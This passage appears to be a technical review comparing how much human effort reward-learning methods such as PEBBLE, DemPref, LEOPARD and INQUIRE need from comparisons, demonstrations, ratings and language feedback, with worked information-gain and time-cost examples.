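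Wrong answers often made performance much worse. An ideal learner could compensate for a 10% error rate with just under twice as many answers, but these learners had no model of how the expert errs, and errors hurt them more than that comparison might suggest. Training the network towards 95% certainty instead of 100%, an adjustment similar to the one from 2017, hardly helped.

Lee and colleagues also tested ways of choosing which pairs to show the expert on the quadruped task. Choosing pairs on which the reward model was uncertain led to higher returns than choosing at random, even though the expert judged more of them ties. Pairs chosen to cover a wide range of behaviour did no better than random ones. In the PEBBLE experiments, choosing uncertain pairs had made little difference on the easier tasks.

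People may be unable to answer the questions that work best when a program answers them. Hejna and Sadigh found that people often couldn't see a difference within the pairs their learner was least certain about, whereas a program can detect any difference in reward. They let people skip questions and, for the Meta-World tasks, chose half of the questions at random. In a small test, four people each gave 48 answers to teach an arm to reach a hidden point. The learner did well as long as at least 75% of the answers agreed with the true reward. At exactly 75%, if errors were independent, each answer would provide at most 0.19 bits and all 48 about 9 bits, so the pre-training must have added considerably more information.

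### Why longer training need not mean more questions

On Walker-walk, PEBBLE made its last query to the teacher after about 200,000 steps and then trained on the learned reward alone. Wang and colleagues' preference-to-reward interface, which queries the expert only when earlier answers leave a reward uncertain, offers a theoretical reason why this can work.

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of three features: distance covered, falls and energy used. The interface compares every run ξ with a fixed reference run ξ₀, and needs the value of

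$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi)-\Phi(\xi_0)\big),$$

where w holds the unknown weights and Φ the feature totals. Once it has measured this value for three runs whose feature differences are independent, it can calculate the value for any other run. It doesn't matter whether the policy then trains for a thousand further runs or a hundred million.

Each measurement takes many answers. If the expert prefers ξ with probability p under the exponential noise model, asking m times gives an estimate of the difference with a standard error of about

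$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}.$$

Estimating the reward gap between two equally good runs with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 answers. If the runs differ by 4 units of reward, it takes about 5,700, because the expert almost always gives the same answer and its frequency gives little information about the size of the gap. Measuring three runs could therefore take from 1,200 to many thousands of answers, but that number is fixed before training starts.

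The argument needs several assumptions. The interface must be given the exact curve that relates reward differences to probabilities, and the curve must not become too flat. The true reward must belong to the family of rewards under consideration, and the reinforcement learning algorithm must tolerate small errors. The family must also be simple enough for a limited number of measurements to determine the rest of the reward function. The theory gives no useful number for the reward networks in PEBBLE, which have more than 130,000 weights.

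In practice, the learner also has to keep asking questions as its policy improves. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. In terms of the example, the early runs gave no information about the value of scoring, so the learner had to ask the expert more questions once its policy could do more.

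Finding the best policy can take far fewer answers than measuring the reward. If only two policies are left and their runs differ by 1 unit of reward, the expert prefers the better one 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 answers is right about 95% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, the same confidence takes around 1,100 answers, though a user who would be content with either policy needs none.

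### Tuning on a reward the user doesn't have

All of these learners have settings, such as learning rates, the length of fragments and the number of questions per session. In a benchmark, an experimenter can train with several settings and keep the one with the highest true reward. A real user of a preference learner doesn't have the true reward to compare settings with, and each attempt may need new answers because a different policy produces different clips.

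In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each task, but did not say what score they used to choose them. For PrefPPO on Meta-World, they chose from twenty combinations of four intervals between sessions and five numbers of questions per session. If each trial used 10,000 comparisons, trying every combination would take 200,000, and a published budget of 10,000 would cover only one trial.

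A person could find the best of twenty finished policies with 19 comparisons, or somewhat more if some are close in quality. Training the other nineteen takes more comparisons than that, unless the learner can reuse old answers when it tries new settings.

Researchers often reuse settings from earlier experiments. Metcalf and colleagues kept those from the original papers, so they avoided a new search but still benefited from the earlier ones. Christiano and colleagues likewise relied mainly on settings that had worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the true reward was available. A user with a familiar kind of robot can reuse such settings too, but there may be no suitable ones for a new kind of task.

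Some tuning is possible with the expert's answers alone. Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37% of the answers for each reward network to check its predictions, and adjusted the training when the network fitted the rest too closely. With 700 comparisons, this leaves roughly 258 answers per network for testing instead of training. The check only covers pairs like those already collected, so it cannot show whether a policy will find new behaviour that the network overrates.

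Tuning on the benchmark's reward can even favour the wrong behaviour. When Lee and colleagues trained the two-legged Walker directly on its official reward, it got the maximum score by walking on one leg. Getting it to use both legs took 200 human comparisons.

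## Which needs less from the expert when demonstrations and comparisons are tested together?

Counting demonstrations in one experiment and comparisons in another doesn't show which input needs less from the expert, because the tasks, learners and targets differ. A fairer test gives both inputs to learners in the same environments. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* with DemPref, a method that starts from demonstrations and then queries the expert for comparisons.

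### How DemPref combines the two inputs

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It gives every possible weight vector w a probability b(w), which is at first the same for all vectors of length at most 1. The demonstrations change these probabilities to

$$b_0(w) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, w\cdot\sum_{\xi\in D}\Phi(\xi)\Big),$$

where D is the set of demonstrations, Φ(ξ) holds the feature totals of run ξ, and β sets how skilled the learner assumes the demonstrator to be. The learner then picks two runs to show the expert. If the expert prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂, the learner multiplies each probability by the chance of that answer under the exponential noise model:

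$$b_{i+1}(w) \propto b_i(w)\,\frac{e^{w\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)}}{e^{w\cdot\Phi(\xi_1)}+e^{w\cdot\Phi(\xi_2)}}.$$

Suppose a robot arm has two features, time spent near a goal and time spent close to the table, and the learner considers only three weight vectors. The expert demonstrates a run with feature totals (2, 1), then prefers a run with totals (1, 4) to one with (3, 0). With β = 1, the probabilities are:

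| Weights | At the start | After the demonstration | After the comparison as well | After the comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only the goal matters | 33% | 39% | 9% | 7% |
| (0.8, 0.6): both matter | 33% | 47% | 64% | 39% |
| (0, 1): only staying low matters | 33% | 14% | 27% | 55% |

The demonstration is evidence mainly against the third vector, and the comparison is evidence mainly against the first. Without the demonstration, the same answer to the comparison would have made the third vector the most likely.

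Under the exponential model, the probability of a demonstration also depends on what else the expert could have done. DemPref simplifies its formula for demonstrations by leaving out the term for these alternatives, so a feature that would have been high in every possible run still gains weight from a demonstration, even though the expert never chose it.

### Why the demonstrations come first

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which extends DemPref, proves that collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. The expert would give the same demonstration at either time, but a learner that has already seen it can choose better comparisons to ask about.

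In the row of eight cells, suppose a clumsy demonstration reveals only which of four pairs of neighbouring cells contains the goal. That provides 2 bits, and one comparison within the pair provides the third. A learner that asks for the comparison before seeing the demonstration has no reason to prefer any pair, so it compares cells 4 and 5 to find out which half contains the goal. The demonstration would have revealed the half anyway, so the learner ends with 2 bits and two candidates.

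The argument is sound for a single question. It is less secure for a series, because DemPref picks each question only for its immediate value, and the paper acknowledges that this greedy choice has no general guarantee. The proof also assumes that watching the robot's runs doesn't change how a person demonstrates. The result covers questions in which the expert picks the best of several runs, the form that Bıyık presents.

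In the same framework, the designer sets the minimum information each question must be expected to provide, and the learner stops asking when no question meets its minimum. For example, if the minimum is 0.1 bits for every question and the best one is expected to provide 0.08, the learner stops. To set these minimums, the designer still has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

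### What one demonstration replaced

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref on three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with a Fetch robot arm. In place of the expert, a program gave zero, one or three demonstrations, each produced by optimising the true reward, and then answered comparisons. The score was the average cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

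| Task | Comparisons after one demonstration | Comparisons alone for the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. The figures of 30 and 35 are approximate at best, since each run was supposed to have only 25 questions. Two more demonstrations helped on the lander, helped on the driving task only during the first ten questions, and slowed learning on Fetch.

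The way DemPref chose its questions probably made comparisons look weaker than they are. It used a criterion called volume removal, which favours pairs whose answer is hard to predict. The later paper proves that two identical runs satisfy this criterion perfectly, although the expert's answer would be useless. Information gain avoids such pairs because it also considers how sure the expert would be. It led to faster learning on all four tasks in a separate simulation.

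Palan and colleagues also tested a variant called iterated correction, in which the expert ranks the demonstration together with two new runs, and the top-ranked of the three is carried into the next question. Starting from a poor demonstration on the lander, ten such rankings did as well as about 20 ordinary comparisons. But a ranking of three runs can carry up to 2.58 bits, so ten of them can carry almost 26. The extra information per answer could account for the whole saving on the lander, though perhaps not on the driving task, where ordinary comparisons needed far more than 25 questions to do as well.

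### A test with people

Palan and colleagues had 15 people each train a physical Fetch arm twice, once by giving five demonstrations to an IRL system and once by giving DemPref one demonstration and 15 answers. The robot then performed the task in layouts it had not been trained on. When asked which robot had done better, participants favoured DemPref by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.02). The study did not include a group that gave only comparisons.

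The researchers had chosen the two budgets so that a simulated expert would reach similar accuracy with either. But that expert produced its demonstrations with an optimiser, while the participants steered the arm from a keyboard, and many of them struggled. The budgets were therefore unequal for the participants, because poor steering affected all of the input to IRL but only a small part of the input to DemPref.

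The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. It had learned too large a weight for avoiding an obstacle, and in one test layout the obstacle was closer than in training. The missing term in the formula for demonstrations could cause this kind of error, because without it, avoiding the obstacle gains weight even if most runs in the training layout stay well clear of it. Palan and colleagues attribute the error to overfitting and expect more varied training layouts and better features to reduce it.

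Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already combined the two inputs with a neural network reward model. Their learner first imitated a human player, then improved on that policy using a reward learned from both sources. On nine Atari games, it beat imitation alone in seven and was strictly superhuman in two. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. This result is more useful to a user than a saving in the number of comparisons, because time measures both inputs in the same unit.

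### Ten thousand of everything

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six simulated walking and swimming tasks, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The expert was again a program, and all six kinds of feedback came from the same trained models and recorded runs.

| Feedback | What the simulated expert supplies |
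|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a fragment |
| Comparison | The better of two fragments |
| Demonstration | A fragment of expert behaviour |
| Correction | A better version of a given fragment |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

Each data set contained 10,000 items of one kind of feedback, with fragments of up to 50 steps. Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each data set and then a policy on each reward model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, but demonstrations did so on the swimming task. In every environment, at least one other kind of feedback did as well as comparisons or better.

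The same number of items carries very different amounts of information depending on the type of feedback. Ten thousand comparisons carry at most 10,000 bits, and 10,000 ratings carry at most about 33,000. Ten thousand demonstrations can contain 500,000 expert actions, equivalent to 500 full runs of 1,000 steps. Descriptions did well, which isn't surprising because they give the learner numerical samples of the true reward across the whole range of recorded behaviour. A person who could supply them could nearly write the reward function.

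The demonstrations were also unusually good. For each starting state, four expert models produced a fragment, and the program kept the best one only if it beat the original. Many of these states came from runs of half-trained policies, so the experts showed how to recover from situations that a normal demonstration would never reach.

Metz and colleagues trained the reward model on demonstrations by pairing each one with random behaviour and always labelling the demonstration as better. Because the label is fixed in advance, it provides no information, and the model learns only from the content of the demonstration. The resulting rewards agreed less closely with the true reward than those learned from comparisons, but on the humanoid they still produced a policy almost as good as the expert's.

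When Metz and colleagues added noise, the rewards learned from comparisons and ratings deteriorated more than those learned from demonstrations. But they simulated poor demonstrations by adding random numbers to the recorded states and actions. A person who steers badly makes related errors from one step to the next and ends up somewhere else, so this test is weak evidence about the keyboard problem on the Fetch arm.

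They also averaged the six reward models. The average matched the best single kind of feedback on Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, but on the walker it did no better than a typical single kind. Even the Half Cheetah result doesn't show that averaging reduces the amount of feedback needed, because the average used six times as much. Since every data set was the same size, the study can't show how little of any kind of feedback would have been enough.

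### LEOPARD

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, train one reward model on both inputs throughout. Their method, LEOPARD, treats every piece of feedback as a statement about order. A comparison puts one fragment above another. A demonstration goes above all of the agent's own runs, and a negative demonstration, which shows what not to do, goes below them. For each run ξ with a set B of runs below it, training raises the probability

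$$\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{e^{R(\xi)}+\sum_{\xi'\in B}e^{R(\xi')}},$$

where R is the total reward that the model predicts. If a demonstration has a predicted reward of 2 and three agent runs have 0 each, this probability is 71%. Raising the demonstration's reward to 4 increases it to 95%.

Each new run by the agent adds a comparison that ranks the demonstration above that run, with no extra work from the expert. On Half Cheetah, one demonstration ends up ranked above nearly 1,800 runs. Most of these comparisons are easy to satisfy because early runs look nothing like expert behaviour, so the learner gains much less from them than from 1,800 expert answers about difficult pairs. The method also assumes that the demonstration is better than every later run, which becomes false if the agent outperforms the demonstration.

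Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four tasks with a simulated expert whose comparisons were noisy. For each task, they first looked for the number of comparisons alone, and the number of demonstrations alone, that let LEOPARD do moderately well. They then tested a mixture with half of each number. The table gives the average final reward over 16 runs, with its standard error.

| Feedback to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
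|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Demonstrations and negative demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

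Demonstrations alone beat comparisons alone on every task except Half Cheetah, where the two tied. The mixture of comparisons and demonstrations did well on all four tasks, but its lead over demonstrations alone on Half Cheetah and Cliff Walking is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. On Lunar Lander it did worse than demonstrations alone, by nearly two standard errors. Brown and colleagues write that the mixture of all three inputs was best on Cliff Walking, but in their reported figures three of the other four did better.

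Cliff Walking shows most clearly that comparisons failed to teach the agent to reach the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal and 100 points if it falls off the cliff. A score of −252 after 250 steps means that it had learned to stay off the cliff but almost never got to the goal, even though the simulated expert had given credit for getting closer to it. A demonstration includes the goal from the start.

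The Cliff Walking scores exclude runs in which the agent fell very often at some point in training. This removed 3 of the 16 runs with demonstrations, 2 of the 16 with the mixture and none with comparisons. A user who cares about the failure probability δ, or about damaging a robot, would want those runs counted.

### Training on one input and then the other

Brown and colleagues also tested the common pipeline of learning a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. For the first stage they used DeepIRL, a version of inverse reinforcement learning with a neural network reward. Each DeepIRL entry in the table is the best result from four training settings.

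| Method and input | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepIRL, all the demonstrations | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |
| DeepIRL, half the demonstrations, then half the comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| LEOPARD, the same halves together | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

Replacing half of the demonstrations with comparisons lowered the pipeline's score on every task, and by a lot on three of them. The same change lowered LEOPARD's scores little or not at all, so having fewer demonstrations is probably not the main cause. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward model can forget what it learned from demonstrations while it trains on comparisons.

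Both methods received the same demonstrations and the same number of comparisons, but LEOPARD had one advantage because it also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which the pipeline can't use.

### How to make budgets equal

Metz and colleagues used equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, as did Larian and colleagues in their gridworld test. Matching the numbers is useful in practice only if a demonstration and a comparison are equally easy to give.

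Brown and colleagues aimed to set the budgets so that comparisons alone and demonstrations alone would score the same on every task. The scores matched on Half Cheetah, but the differences elsewhere partly reflect the choice of budgets, and more comparisons might have closed the gap on Ant. The design is better suited to testing mixtures. If the inputs were interchangeable at the chosen rate, half of each budget would do as well as all of either. A mixture that does better is therefore evidence that they complement each other, though that evidence is weak on these four tasks.

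Equalising the bits of information in demonstrations and comparisons would be more principled but is hard, because the information in a demonstration depends on the learner. DemPref reduces a whole demonstration to its feature totals, only four numbers on the driving task, while a learner that copies actions uses every step.

Experimenters can avoid choosing an exchange rate between demonstrations and comparisons by reporting all the combinations that reach the same target. On the driving task, 30 comparisons alone did as well as one demonstration and 10 comparisons. The demonstration is therefore worth giving if it takes a particular user less effort than 20 comparisons. On Fetch, it would have to take less effort than 10 comparisons.

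No single figure can describe how many comparisons a demonstration replaces, because the number changes with what the learner already has. In the simulated version of the task, the first demonstration replaced ten comparisons. In the budgets for the test with people on the same task, four additional demonstrations replaced 15 comparisons, or fewer than four each. The two figures refer to different levels of accuracy, but we would expect a drop if later demonstrations largely repeat the first.

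### When a second input doesn't help

A second input helps when it covers what the first one misses. On Cliff Walking, demonstrations showed the agent a goal that it had failed to reach using comparisons. On the Fetch arm, comparisons corrected weights that clumsy demonstrations had distorted. On Lunar Lander and Ant, the simulated demonstrations were already good, and under a fixed budget each comparison replaced part of a demonstration.

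Negative demonstrations, which came from agents trained to get the lowest possible reward, fit the same pattern. On Cliff Walking, such an agent demonstrates the one serious mistake a learner is likely to make. On Half Cheetah and Ant, the worst possible behaviour is probably something a learner would rarely do, so demonstrating it helped less than another good demonstration would have.

The remaining failures occurred because the learner gave too much weight to an unreliable input. In preliminary trials on Half Cheetah, Metz and colleagues found that pairs of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type, and including them lowered the average.

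DemPref has the same weakness when β is too high. Suppose a clumsy demonstration makes a wrong weight vector look 1.65 times as likely as the right one. If the expert makes the same mistake in three demonstrations, the wrong vector looks 4.5 times as likely, because the formula treats the errors as independent evidence. If each answer then has a 73% chance of favouring the right vector by 2.7 to 1 and a 27% chance of favouring the wrong one by the same ratio, it takes three or four answers on average to get back to even odds.

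## What does each kind of answer cost a person?

On the driving task that Palan and colleagues simulated, one demonstration replaced about 20 comparisons. This saves time for someone who can record a demonstration in a minute, but not for someone who needs an afternoon to learn the controls. Counting inputs hides this difference, so each count has to be multiplied by the time and effort one input takes.

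### From counts to cost

If the expert gives $n_i$ inputs of type i, and each costs $c_i$, the total cost is

$$C = \sum_i n_i c_i.$$

The unit can be seconds, money or a measure of effort, as long as it is the same for every type. In the 2012 experiment, about fifteen comparisons did the work of one demonstration. The comparisons were therefore cheaper if

$$15\,c_{\text{comparison}} < c_{\text{demonstration}},$$

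which holds only if a demonstration costs more than 15 times as much as a comparison.

The times in this example are invented. Suppose a video of the mountain car shows 20 steps per second. A full run of 1,000 steps then lasts 50 seconds, and a 50-step clip lasts 2.5 seconds. The expert takes 5 seconds to decide after watching. A competent driver needs 2 minutes to record a demonstration, including a failed attempt, and a beginner needs 10 minutes of practice first.

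| What the expert gives | Calculation in seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15 comparisons of short clips | 15 × (2 × 2.5 + 5) | 2.5 minutes |
| 15 comparisons of full runs, remembering the best so far | 16 × 50 + 15 × 5 | 14.6 minutes |
| 15 comparisons of full runs, watching the best again each time | 15 × (2 × 50 + 5) | 26.3 minutes |
| One demonstration by a competent driver | 120 | 2 minutes |
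| One demonstration by a beginner | 600 + 120 | 12 minutes |

Giving a demonstration takes less effort than comparing pairs of full runs, even for a beginner. If the pairs are short clips instead, comparing them takes a beginner less effort than demonstrating, provided that fifteen pairs of clips teach the learner as much as fifteen pairs of full runs. Clips this short may show too little for that.

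Practice is a one-off cost, so it needs its own term:

$$C = \sum_i (f_i + n_i c_i),$$

where $f_i$ is the cost of learning to give inputs of type i and counts only if the person uses that type. Suppose the same beginner teaches many tasks, each of which takes either one demonstration or fifteen comparisons of clips. A demonstration takes 30 seconds less per task, so the 10 minutes of practice pay off after 20 tasks.

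An expert can spend more time waiting for questions than answering them. If the learner takes two minutes to prepare each question and the expert has to stay nearby, fifteen questions add half an hour of waiting, which is longer than any total in the table.

The cost of a question can also depend on when it comes. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that works beside a person and has to decide when to interrupt. The cost $C_q(t)$ is highest just after a question and falls in a straight line to a minimum, where t is the time since that question. The robot asks again only if

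$$H(g) > C_q(t)\,\log n,$$

where H(g) is the entropy of its beliefs about the person's goal and n is the number of plausible goals. With eight goals, log₂ n is 3 bits. If the cost falls from 0.9 to 0.3 over a minute, the robot must be uncertain by more than 2.7 bits to ask again at once, but by only 0.9 bits after a minute. The straight line is an assumption about people, and other shapes are just as plausible.

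### Workload and time in user studies

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the workload of answering comparisons with that of guiding a robot arm by hand. It used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that rates six kinds of demand from 0 to 100. Twelve people watched pairs of simulated runs in which an arm carried a mug of coffee, and chose the better run in each pair. In an earlier study, twelve other people had corrected an arm's behaviour by moving it by hand.

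| Average rating | Comparisons | Guiding the arm by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. It also accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload, so there is little evidence that comparisons were mentally easier. Each group contained different people, so part of any difference could come from how they use the scale.

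For the comparisons in the table, the robot began each set of questions by naming the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asking the person to focus on it. When the same participants answered questions without this explanation, their overall workload was about 25, slightly above that of the people who guided the arm. The lower workload for comparisons may therefore be due more to the explanation than to the type of input.

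Explanations made the answers more useful as well as easier to give. After ten questions per task, the rewards learned from answers with explanations were significantly better. But an answer about one feature gives little information about how to balance it against the others. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but then the learned reward got worse with more answers. Some participants also disliked having to ignore the other features. A learner could drop the explanations after the first few questions, though Merker and colleagues did not test this.

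These ratings measure how demanding the work felt, so they can't go straight into the cost formula. A total would also need the time spent on each input, because an hour of easy work can be a greater burden than five minutes of hard work.

Demonstrations can be easy to give when the controls are simple. In 2021, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four types of input in a study with 144 people. Half of them worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and the other half on captions for images. In the landing task, each person

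- flew the spacecraft with the keyboard,
- gave single videos a thumbs-up or thumbs-down,
- chose the better of two videos, and
- marked the best part of a video with a slider.

Participants rated their mental effort. They also pressed a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and slower reactions indicated a higher mental load. Marking the best part was the most demanding and least usable type of answer on both tasks. Demonstrations and thumbs were the least demanding, with comparisons in between.

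Palan and colleagues' participants, by contrast, struggled to steer a robot arm from a keyboard, but an arm with many joints is much harder to control than a spacecraft with four possible actions. The effort a demonstration takes therefore depends heavily on the machine and its controls, and a figure from one robot may be useless for another. Koppol and colleagues also asked for only five inputs of each type, too few to show how tiring each type becomes.

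Giving a typed comment can take less time than comparing two runs. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) had ten people teach a robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 comparisons and 20 comments such as "move farther from the stove". Comments took 11.3% less time on average, because people had to watch only one run for each comment and hesitated for a long time when comparing nearly equal runs.

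The participants' opinions were more mixed. Nine of the ten called comments time-efficient and only one said this of comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six). Someone who values convenience over speed could reasonably prefer comparisons, even though they are slower.

A comment can also carry more than one bit, since it names what should change and implies that this matters more than other changes. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that learning from language was almost twice as fast overall as learning from comparisons. If the saving per answer was about 11%, the learner must also have needed around 40% fewer answers. These figures exclude the preparation before the spoon task study, when Hirota and colleagues collected 321 robot runs and 496 sentences to teach the system how words relate to movements.

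### Asking for the most information at the lowest cost

A learner that can ask for several types of input could compare their costs before each question. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, built such a learner. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction of one of its runs, a comparison, or a yes-or-no judgement of a single run. For each type, it finds the question with the highest expected information gain $G_i$. It then chooses the type with the highest value of

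$$\frac{G_i}{\log \lambda_i},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the cost of that type. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs themselves, at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no judgement.

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost is different from dividing by the cost itself. The information gains in this example are invented:

| Type of input | Expected gain in bits | Cost | Gain divided by cost | Gain divided by log cost |
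|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.0 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Comparison | 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Yes-or-no judgement | 0.6 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The yes-or-no judgement gives the most information per unit of cost, but INQUIRE would choose the demonstration because it uses the logarithm of cost, which reduces a fourfold difference to a factor of 1.86. The factor also depends on the unit. If the costs of 20 and 5 were minutes, writing them as 1,200 and 300 seconds would reduce it to 1.24, even though the person's work would be the same.

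Fitzgerald and colleagues tested INQUIRE on four simulated problems, with a program as the teacher. When all types of answer cost the same, it usually requested one demonstration and then comparisons. With the assigned costs, it requested more yes-or-no judgements. Averaged over the problems, it learned more accurate rewards for the same cost than learners that used a single type of answer, or a fixed number of demonstrations followed by comparisons.

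Part of the advantage came from recognising when another demonstration would be redundant. If every question must start from the same state, a second demonstration looks much like the first, so the learner gains little by asking for it, even if it is easy to give.

The assigned costs may not match the effort real people make. INQUIRE assigns a demonstration four times the cost of a yes-or-no judgement, but Koppol and colleagues found that both were among the least mentally demanding kinds of answer. With costs based on that study, INQUIRE would ask for demonstrations more often. Fitzgerald and colleagues present INQUIRE's costs only as an example and expect them to differ between applications.

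Any such method has to put information and effort on the same scale. One of the baselines in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) does this by multiplying the cost of asking for a preference or a skill demonstration by a factor β, then comparing the result with the gain from asking. The value of β determines how often the robot asks the person.

### How people differ from simulated experts

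A simulated expert applies the benchmark's reward, but a person may care about something else. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, had five volunteers compare short clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide for difficult cases. In some pairs, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues do not report how many pairs this happened in.

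A simulated expert would count those answers as mistakes. More answers can make up for random mistakes, but when a person consistently prefers graceful movement, more answers only make the learner more certain of that preference. If the goal is to satisfy this person, the benchmark's reward is wrong, and a learner could score lower on the benchmark because it learned the preference correctly.

People can also give a misleading answer because they overlooked something. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own attention level. For features $\phi_l$ with weights $w_l$ and attention levels $\beta_l$, a person prefers run A to run B with probability

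$$\frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)\big)+\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)\big)}.$$

Suppose run A keeps the mug more upright, which is worth 1 unit of reward, and run B stays farther from the laptop, which is worth 2 units. Someone who notices both features, with an attention level of 1 for each, prefers B 73% of the time. Someone who looks only at the mug prefers A 73% of the time. A learner that assumes full attention would infer from the second person's answers that the laptop hardly matters. That person may answer consistently, so checking for contradictions would not reveal the problem.

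People judge near-equal pairs more slowly and less accurately than other pairs, while a program ranks them instantly. B-Pref's simulated teachers can skip such pairs or declare ties, and *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposes that the learner favour questions people find easy to answer. Bıyık reports that adding an "about the same" option made his methods easier to use and let them learn from less data. Cao and colleagues instead asked their volunteers to avoid ties, so some answers were probably close to guesses, especially early in training, when both runs in a pair are often bad.

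People also tire, so each answer may take longer as a session goes on. If the first comparison takes 10 seconds and each one takes 2% longer than the last, fifteen comparisons take 173 seconds instead of 150 seconds, and a hundred take 52 minutes instead of 17 minutes. The 2% rate is invented, but with any such growth, methods that need many answers are at a greater disadvantage than the simple formula suggests.

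A person's standards can also shift during a session. In the spoon study, ratings of the robot that learned from comments fell between the fifth and tenth answers. Hirota and colleagues suggest that people may have been more lenient early on, or that the earlier average was high by chance. Ten participants are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Hurrying may be a false economy. If a person answers in 10 seconds with 15% errors, an ideal learner needs about 26 seconds of the person's time per bit. If the same person takes 14 seconds and makes 5% errors, it needs about 20. Existing learners can benefit even more from careful answers. Cao and colleagues trained a simulated arm to press a button, using answers from a program that gave the wrong label at a fixed rate:

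| Source of the reward | Success with 10% wrong labels | Success with 15% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone (MRN) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Comparisons and a hand-written reward | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Comparisons and a reward written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Comparisons and a reward learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

Going from 10% to 15% errors reduces the information that each answer can carry by only about a quarter, but success fell much further in most rows. The last three rows use the residual reward model, which starts from an existing reward $r^0$ and learns only a correction $r'$ from comparisons:

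$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a).$$

The existing reward gives the policy some guidance even when many answers are wrong. But somebody has to write it or give the demonstrations.

In the test with volunteers, the existing reward was only the distance between the robot's hand and the window handle. With 400 human answers, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which learned from comparisons alone. So a few minutes of an engineer's time may have saved the volunteers from giving hundreds more answers. But a user who can't program would need someone else to write the reward.

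### When an AI model supplies the answers

A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can replace the person as the judge. Bıyık cites RL-VLM-F, which builds its reward from such a model's comparisons. This brings the human cost of each comparison in the cost formula close to zero, so the learner can use thousands of them. The person still has to describe the task, and the quality of the answers depends on how well the model interprets that description and the images. Bıyık points out that these models were trained mainly on videos of people, so they may judge robots less accurately.

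His group's more recent method, ReWiND, drops comparisons. It trains a reward model to estimate how much of a task the robot has completed at each moment of a video. The training data includes a few demonstrations per task and copies of demonstrations played partly in reverse, which look like the robot undoing its progress. For a new task, the person supplies only a written instruction. On new simulated Meta-World tasks, ReWiND achieved much higher success rates than earlier approaches when data was scarce. These results don't show how often a vision-language model's comparisons agree with a person's, and the demonstrations for the training tasks are still human input.

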